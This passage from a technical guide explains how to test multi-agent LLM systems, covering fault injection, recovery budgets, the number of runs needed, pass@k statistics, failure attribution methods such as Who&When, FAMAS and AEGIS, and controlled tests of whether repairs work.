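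The study also separates three things that people often call recovery: prevention, where the agent never relies on the fault; revision, where it later corrects its statement; and repair, where someone undoes the damage. In 26 of the 27 runs where the evidence came late, the agent no longer stood by the false report at the end, which counts as revision. If the agent had already told the customer to travel on the new date, correcting its belief would not undo the trip.

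Automated judges did not measure these events reliably. He and colleagues adapted the diagnostic tool AgentRx by giving it a description of each fault. AgentRx found 82% of the runs in which an agent had relied on the fault, but identified the exact step in only 51%. It also flagged 16 of 30 runs in which the agent had not relied on the fault. It found only 9% of the cases in which contrary evidence never appeared in the run. Teams that use a model to label their injection runs should check its verdicts and the steps it identifies against a sample labelled by people.

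### Testing recovery with equal budgets

A fair comparison of recovery methods requires giving each the same number of attempts, because a system that tries ten times will usually recover more often than one that tries once. *Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems* (Suresh Babu and Agrawal, 2026) does this for an orchestrator that classifies a failure and then chooses a matching response. For example, the orchestrator waits and retries after a timeout, but fetches new information if what it has is out of date.

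They compared it with an orchestrator that simply retries and one that discards the attempt and makes a new plan, using 100 simulated tasks.

| Recovery method | Success with 1 attempt | With 2 attempts | With 3 attempts | With 5 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching response | 94.0% | 97.8% | 99.2% | 100.0% |
| New plan | 88.2% | 94.3% | 97.8% | 99.3% |
| Retry only | 85.3% | 93.8% | 96.7% | 99.2% |

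Choosing how to respond to a fault helped most when few attempts were allowed. With five attempts, plain retries did almost as well. Results by fault type are more useful to a tester than these averages. In runs where a fault occurred, the new orchestrator always succeeded when the fault was outdated or contradictory information, but it succeeded in only 79.3% of runs with a timeout and 75.3% of runs with an unavailable tool.

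Orchestrators needed a verifier to catch faults that produced no error message. When tools returned plausible but wrong results, 13.2% to 17.6% of outputs from orchestrators without a verifier were wrong and undetected, compared with none from orchestrators with one. This verifier ran on simulated tasks with known answers, and a real one is unlikely to be perfect.

The comparison may also have exposed the methods to different faults on the same task. Suresh Babu and Agrawal describe the faults as matched across methods, but the random seed for each fault depended partly on the method. The seed also changed with each attempt, so a retry had a new chance of avoiding the fault. This makes retries look more effective than they would be during a long outage. A smaller check with a live model could not show a difference between the methods, because all three succeeded in all of their 30 runs.

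Developers can apply the same approach to their own system by testing three versions of each fault. In the bridge team, the assignment to searcher 2 could disappear once, disappear every time, or disappear while the search tool is also down. After a single loss, the framework should resend the assignment and the team should finish. If the loss persists, the run should stop within its limits and report the problem. Each version should have the same budget for messages, time and money, and the tester should record how much of it the recovery used. The tester should also check the log kept outside the framework to confirm that no retry repeated a payment or another irreversible action.

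## How many runs are needed, and what caused a failure

Live models behave differently from run to run, so a single success is weak evidence of how often a team of agents fails. This variation also makes the cause of a failure hard to find, because a second attempt may succeed even though nobody has fixed anything.

### How many runs reveal a rare failure

Suppose a failure occurs in 2% of runs and the runs are independent. The chance that *n* runs all avoid it is 0.98ⁿ, so the chance of seeing it at least once is 1 − 0.98ⁿ.

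| Runs | Chance of seeing the failure at least once |
|---|---|
| 10 | 18% |
| 50 | 64% |
| 100 | 87% |
| 149 | 95% |
| 228 | 99% |

If a failure occurs in 2% of runs, a tester needs 149 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Dividing 3 by the failure rate gives nearly the same number (3 ÷ 0.02 = 150) and works for any rare failure.

The same arithmetic limits what a tester can claim after a series of clean runs. If the true failure rate were 1%, 300 runs without a failure would happen only 4.9% of the time. After 300 clean runs, a tester can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 1%. A system that handles 10,000 requests a day could still fail on almost 100 of them. A single failure in the 300 runs would raise the upper limit to about 1.6%. To claim a rate below 0.1%, the tester needs about 3,000 clean runs.

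Comparing two versions takes more runs. If a change halves the failure rate from 10% to 5%, a tester needs about 435 runs of each version for an 80% chance of detecting the improvement, with a 5% risk of seeing a difference where none exists. Many faults in ordinary code don't require this many runs, because a scripted model can trigger them every time. These calculations matter mostly for live runs and faults that depend on timing.

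### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

Benchmarks use two similar names for very different measures. If each run succeeds with probability *p*, then:

- pass@k, the chance of at least one success in *k* tries, is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ
- pass^k, the chance that all *k* tries succeed, is pᵏ

If a system succeeds on 90% of runs, at least one of eight runs will almost certainly succeed, but the chance that all eight succeed is only 43%. The chance of at least one success is the right measure for a team that uses agents to write code and can discard every attempt that fails a reliable test. A team whose agents answer customers needs the chance that all eight succeed, because each customer gets only one attempt.

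The formula pᵏ assumes that every run has the same chance of success, which is rarely true across different tasks. A team that always solves 90 of 100 tasks and never solves the other ten has an average success rate of 90%. Its chance of solving a randomly chosen task eight times in a row is also 90%, rather than the 43% the formula gives. Testers should therefore calculate pass^k for each task and then average the results.

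*Repair or Resample?* (Luan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) repeated 54 successful runs of real multi-agent systems on web tasks, three times each, with the model's temperature at zero. Of the 162 repeats, 85 failed. Only 15 of the 54 runs succeeded in all three repeats, compared with the six or so expected if every repeat had the same 48% chance of success. Some tasks were evidently much more stable than others, and a single success was poor evidence that the system could complete any of them reliably.

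### Why single-agent success rates don't multiply

Multiplying the success rates of separately tested agents predicts the team's success rate only if errors are independent and nobody corrects them. Under those assumptions, five agents that are each right 95% of the time would form a team that is right 77% of the time.

Multiplying the searchers' success rates can give far too low an estimate of how often the bridge team gets both dates right, because it ignores verification and retries. Suppose each searcher finds the correct date 90% of the time. If the verifier catches every wrong date and the searcher gets one more try with the same 90% chance, each date is correct 99% of the time and both are correct 98% of the time. Multiplying the two first-try rates gives only 81%.

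Shared errors can make the estimate too low or too high. If both searchers use the same model and tend to fail on the same questions, both may be right in almost 90% of runs instead of 81%. Shared errors are more dangerous in checks. Two independent verifiers that each miss 10% of wrong dates would both miss only 1%. If they run on the same model and overlook the same mistakes, together they will still miss 10%, the same as one verifier alone.

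Multiplication also leaves out problems between agents, such as a lost message or an agent starting too early, so measuring the team's reliability requires running the whole team.

### More repeats or more tasks

Three hundred failure-free runs of one bridge question are evidence that the system is reliable on that question. They are weak evidence for other bridge questions, and almost none for a question with three bridges.

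Most test sets include several tasks and run each more than once. Statisticians estimate the equivalent number of independent runs by dividing the total number of runs by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the number of runs per task and ρ measures how similar the outcomes within a task are, from 0 (no more alike than outcomes from different tasks) to 1 (identical). With 30 tasks, ten runs each and ρ = 0.5, the 300 runs provide about as much evidence as 55 independent ones. Running 300 different tasks once each would give a more precise estimate of overall reliability, but it could not show which tasks are unstable. A tester who needs both can run many tasks a few times each and then repeat the ones that matter most.

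Runs of a single task can depend on each other too. If a cache returns the first answer to later runs, or the provider has an outage during the test, 20 repeats may amount to one observation.

### What ReliabilityBench measured

*ReliabilityBench* combines repeated runs with reworded tasks and injected tool faults. Its 20 tasks cover scheduling, travel, customer support and online shopping. The rewordings use synonyms, reorder the requirements or add irrelevant details. None of these should change the correct final state, so the same check, such as whether the database holds a confirmed reservation for the right passenger, works for every wording. A team can therefore add test inputs without writing new checks. For the bridge team, swapping the order of the two bridges in the question should leave the answer unchanged.

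The main experiment ran each task twice under every combination of three wording levels, two fault levels and two agent designs, with Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o. Including separate tests of individual faults, there were 1,280 runs. Gemini's success rate fell from 96.9% with the original wording to 88.1% with the heaviest rewording. GPT-4o's rate with the heaviest rewording was 88.8%, so the weakness was not specific to Gemini. When rewording and tool faults were combined, Gemini's rate was 84.0%.

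The finer comparisons are much weaker than they look because each condition had only 80 runs. Agents succeeded in 93.75% of runs when tools rejected requests for exceeding a rate limit and 98.75% when tools timed out, a difference of four runs. With heavy rewording, ReAct, which alternates reasoning with actions, succeeded in 90.0% of runs, compared with 86.3% for Reflexion, which adds a step for reflecting on mistakes. That three-run difference is too small to show that simpler designs are more robust.

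Some of the published domain success rates, such as 87.5% and 91.7%, also don't fit the design, because five tasks run twice can only give multiples of 10%. The claim that single-run results overstate reliability by 20% to 40% does not follow from the reported results. All the agents worked alone on artificial tasks, and two repeats are too few to measure consistency over many runs. The benchmark is more useful to testers as a design to copy than as a source of expected failure rates for a team of agents.

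### The responsible agent and the decisive step

Once a run has failed, someone has to find out what to repair. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin et al., 2025) defines a mistake as decisive if replacing it with a correct action would make the failed run succeed, with all earlier steps kept the same and later steps allowed to respond to the change. The step with the earliest decisive mistake is the decisive error step, and the agent that made that mistake is the responsible agent.

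This is a counterfactual test because the result depends on what would have happened if one step had been different. Suppose a searcher in the bridge team reports a wrong date, the verifier approves it and the writer names the wrong bridge. Correcting the searcher's report would save the run. The run would also be saved if the verifier rejected the report and the searcher then found the right date. Both mistakes are therefore decisive, but under the definition the searcher is responsible for the failure because its mistake came first.

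Improving the verifier might still be the better fix, since it could catch similar mistakes from either searcher. *ReplayRCA* (2026), a benchmark for diagnosing failures by replay, similarly gives credit for an effective repair even if it doesn't address the earliest cause.

The definition also assumes that one agent acts at a time, so it needs adapting for searchers that work in parallel. If two searchers each make a mistake that would ruin the answer on its own, correcting only one still leaves the run a failure, so no single step is decisive. The definition covers only mistakes by agents. If the framework lost a message, blaming an agent would lead developers to repair the wrong part of the system.

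### Finding the step by reading the log

Zhang, Yin and colleagues also built Who&When, a dataset of 184 failures from 127 multi-agent systems. An algorithm generated 126 of the systems, and the other was Magentic-One, a hand-built team with agents for browsing the web and reading files. Three experts spent a total of 84 hours labelling the agent and step responsible for each failure. They were unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels and settled those by discussion.

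GPT-4o then looked for the responsible agent and step in three ways: reading the whole log at once, reading it step by step until it noticed a mistake, or repeatedly choosing the half of the log it judged to contain the mistake. The table averages the results for both groups of systems, with and without access to the correct answer.

| Method | Correct agent | Correct step |
|---|---|---|
| Whole log at once | 53.5% | 8.7% |
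| Step by step | 32.1% | 14.2% |
| Repeated halving | 40.5% | 13.6% |
| Random guess | 20.6% | 11.6% |

Even the best method was barely better than guessing at identifying the exact step that caused a failure, and accuracy fell to almost zero in the longest logs, which had 93 to 130 steps. When results were combined across logs, however, all three methods correctly identified Magentic-One's web-browsing agent as the most frequent cause of failure, so a team could use the methods' labels to decide which agent to examine first.

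Newer models may read long logs better than GPT-4o. A deeper limitation is that the experts also worked from logs. They judged which correction would have saved the run but did not test this by making the correction and rerunning the system. Even a method that matches their labels perfectly may therefore miss the actual cause.

### Comparing many runs of the same task

Spectrum analysis uses repeated runs as evidence of what caused a failure. Programmers have long used it to find faulty code, treating a line as suspicious if it runs mostly in failed tests. *Who is Introducing the Failure?* (Ge, Xie and colleagues, 2025) presents FAMAS, a tool that adapts the method to agents.

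FAMAS runs a failed task 20 more times. A language model converts each log into entries that record an agent, its action and the resulting state, and then groups entries with the same meaning. The score for each entry starts from this formula:

score = ½ × [F ÷ (all failed runs) + F ÷ (F + S)]

F is the number of failed runs that contain the entry, and S is the number of successful runs that contain it. Suppose the bridge team fails in 12 of 21 runs, and a searcher opens an outdated page in 10 of the failed runs and one successful run. The score is ½ × (10/12 + 10/11) = 0.87. The planner's assignment is harmless, but it occurs in all 21 runs and scores ½ × (12/12 + 12/21) = 0.79. To separate such cases better, FAMAS also considers how often an agent repeats an action and what share of the agent's activity that action makes up.

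On the Who&When failures, FAMAS identified the responsible agent in 57.6% of cases and the responsible action in 29.4%. When GPT-4o read the log instead, the best results were 54.6% and 19.7%. Most of the gain came from Magentic-One, where FAMAS found the responsible action in 41.4% of cases, compared with 23.8% for the generated systems.

The method is slow, averaging 105 minutes per diagnosis, and it needs both successful and failed runs. If every rerun fails, the score shows only how common each action is. The method also finds associations rather than causes. A searcher may retry a search mainly in runs that have already gone wrong, which would make the harmless retry look like a cause of the failure.

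### Labels from deliberate errors

Researchers can avoid relying on expert opinion by creating failures whose cause they already know. *AEGIS* (Kong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) started with successful runs from six frameworks, used a language model to insert errors into an agent's input or output, and kept the runs that then failed. This produced 9,533 labelled trajectories, more than 50 times as many as Who&When. The labels name the faulty agents and the types of error, but not the step where the error occurred.

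The researchers trained several models on this data and evaluated them with F1, a score that drops if a model names agents that didn't cause the failure or misses agents that did. F1 scores can't be compared directly with the accuracy figures above.

| Qwen2.5-14B, F1 score | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty agent, Aegis test set | 35.8% | 76.5% |
| Faulty agent, Who&When | 49.9% | 51.1% |
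| Agent and error type, Aegis test set | 5.5% | 16.6% |
| Agent and error type, Who&When | 0.0% | 4.0% |

Training more than doubled the score for finding the faulty agent in artificial failures but hardly changed it for natural ones. The model had probably learned what inserted errors look like. Kong and colleagues saw a related problem during training. After two passes through the data, scores on Who&When began to fall while scores on their own test set kept rising.

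The labels are also valid only if the run would have succeeded without the inserted error. The researchers used a temperature of zero to keep runs stable, but repeated runs by Luan and colleagues show that this doesn't guarantee that a task that succeeded once will succeed again. Results are probably more stable on mathematics problems, which make up part of the Aegis data, than on web tasks.

### Finding runtime faults in telemetry

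The methods described so far look for an agent's mistake. In *When Agentic Executions Fail*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) asked whether language models can find faults in the surrounding software from telemetry, which records the timing, status, inputs and outputs of each operation. They built five systems that each combined agents from CrewAI, LangGraph and AutoGen. They ran each system on each of five inputs, once without a fault and once with each of ten types of injected fault. This produced 275 traces, from which they removed all signs of the injection.

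The best detector, DeepSeek-v4-pro, identified the right type of fault in 24.8% of the faulty traces, compared with about 9% for a random guess. It identified the faulty component in 31% of cases and both type and component in 22%. The next table shows how often its three most likely answers included the right type. Three random guesses would include it in about seven of 25 traces.

| Fault | Found, out of 25 | Evidence in the trace |
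|---|---|---|
| A tool returns an error | 24 | An error status |
| A message between agents times out | 23 | A timeout error |
| A tool is about 15 seconds late | 11 | A long duration |
| A task goes to the wrong agent | 10 | An unexpected recipient |
| A tool call repeats in a loop | 2 | At least three identical calls |
| A safety check lets a forbidden request through | 1 | A "pass" that should be a refusal |
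| An oversized response fills the model's context | 0 | An unusually large output |

The model was reliable only when the trace contained an explicit error. It missed almost all the loops, which a few lines of code could find by counting identical calls. The paper leaves such a rule-based detector for future work, but teams can already use the order and limit rules described earlier for this purpose.

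A matched clean run helped detect faults that need a comparison. It raised the detection rate of a smaller model, Qwen3-14B, by 55 percentage points for oversized responses and by 35 points for slow tools. It did not help with the bypassed safety check, which returned "pass" in both traces. To catch that fault, a tester has to specify which requests the check should refuse.

Automated diagnoses can also vary between runs. When Zhang, Li and colleagues ran DeepSeek-v4-pro a second time on the same traces, its first-choice diagnosis changed in 48% of cases. A team that uses a model to diagnose failures should repeat the diagnosis before acting on it.

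### A repair has to beat a plain rerun

When a method suggests a cause, it has to be tested by checking whether removing that cause helps. One successful rerun is not enough, because a failure can disappear without any repair. Luan and colleagues examined 536 failed runs of AG2 (a framework derived from AutoGen), CrewAI and Magentic-One. When they restarted a task, the same failure came back in only 68% of attempts. When they replayed the recorded steps up to the point of failure and then continued live, it came back in 81%.

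They then compared six ways of rescuing the failed runs.

| Method | Attempts allowed | Failed runs rescued |
|---|---|---|
| Correct the last step | 1 | 1.3% |
| Correct a random step | 1 | 3.7% |
| Restart with a critic's feedback | 3 | 3.7% |
| Restart after the team reflects on its mistakes | 3 | 4.3% |
| Restart without any feedback | 3 | 6.9% |
| Correct a step with visible symptoms | 1 | 20.1% |

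The critic's feedback was no better than a plain restart. Without that comparison, the critic would seem to have repaired 3.7% of failures. Some restarts succeeded by accident. One task was to find how often it had snowed in Chicago on New Year's Eve. A restarted team gave the accepted answer of 30%, but according to its output, it had relied on general patterns instead of the required records.

Correcting a suspicious step did far better with a single attempt. The method chose the step and gave specific instructions for repairing it, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the choice from that of the instructions. The experiment also lacked a useful control, which was to continue from the same step without changing anything. The study used only one model, and language models judged whether a failure had recurred.

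*MASIF* (2026), a study of hidden failures in multi-agent systems, restored each run at a suspected mistake and continued it either with the step corrected or unchanged, as a control. In four of seven combinations of system and task set, correction rescued substantially more runs than continuing unchanged. On one set of mathematics problems, however, 42.1% of failed runs succeeded when continued unchanged, and correction brought no clear benefit.

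Chance successes of this size can defeat a simple acceptance rule. According to *Repairs for Whom?* (2026), the debugging method DoVer accepts a repair that succeeds in two of three replays. If unchanged replays succeed 42.1% of the time, a useless repair would pass this test 38% of the time. The tester should instead measure:

effect of the repair = success rate with the correction − success rate without it

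Both groups should start from the same restored point and contain the same number of runs. A repair that will become permanent also needs testing on runs that originally succeeded, because it could break them.

Some methods skip the rerun. *CausalFlow* (2026) describes a tool that tests repairs by running them for code and mathematics tasks, but has a language model predict the outcome for web-browsing tasks. A prediction can help choose which repairs to try, but it can't confirm that they work.

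Restoring a run accurately is difficult too. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, saved 24 states of a test environment whose tools failed at random. They restored each state five times, and the five copies always agreed. Yet the copies differed from the original run in nine of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. The saved state omitted the position of the random-number generator, and restoring that too removed every difference. A tester should therefore compare an unchanged replay with the original run, since comparing replays only with each other can miss the problem.

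If the mistake also changed something outside the conversation, such as by triggering a payment, the tester has to undo that change too or start from an earlier point.

### Diagnosing an early answer

Suppose the bridge team runs 50 live tasks, and in six of them the writer answers before searcher 2 has reported. Each of these six runs contains only five messages: two assignments, one result, the verifier's approval and the answer. Two of the six answers happen to be correct, but all six runs break the rule that the verifier needs both results.

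The tester first checks the trace against an independent record of model calls and message deliveries, which confirms that searcher 2's result arrived late.

Next, the tester replays the recorded responses but withholds searcher 2's result. The outcome, together with the instructions and code that control the verifier, points to the level at which the problem occurs.

| What the tester finds | Likely level | Repair |
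|---|---|---|
| The developer's condition starts the verifier after any one result | Application | Correct the condition |
| The condition requires both results, but the framework starts the verifier after one, even in a minimal program without the team's other code | Framework | Report the bug, then upgrade, patch or avoid the feature |
| The design lets the verifier start early and tells it to wait for both results, but its model approves after one | Model decision | Change the prompt, the model or the design |

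Suppose the last row applies. The verifier's request contained the right instruction, so the framework did not lose it. To test whether the early approval caused the wrong answers, the tester takes one of the four runs with a wrong answer and restores it to the point just before the approval. The tester changes nothing in 20 continuations and lets the model decide again. In another 20, the tester replaces the model's decision with a message that it is waiting for searcher 2.

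If the team gives the right answer in eight of the 20 unchanged continuations and 16 of the 20 corrected ones, the correction raised the success rate by 40 percentage points. If the correction had no effect, an increase at least this large would occur only about 1% of the time. The early approval therefore contributed to the failure in this run. Because eight continuations succeeded without the correction, a single successful rerun with it would not have shown that it helped. The four failures after the correction suggest that there are other causes too, such as a bad search result.

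The team could reword the verifier's prompt and measure the result in new live runs. Early answers occurred in six of the 50 original runs (12%). If the rate were still 12%, the chance of 24 new runs with no early answers would be under 5%. But six failures in 50 runs are also compatible with a true rate of about 5%, and the team would then need 59 runs with no early answers to have equally strong evidence of an improvement. The runs should cover different questions, because 59 repeats of one question could miss the wording that leads the verifier to approve too soon.

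Alternatively, the developer can change the code so that the verifier cannot start until both results arrive, then confirm the change with the scripted test for joins described earlier. The team would still need live runs to measure how often its answers are right.
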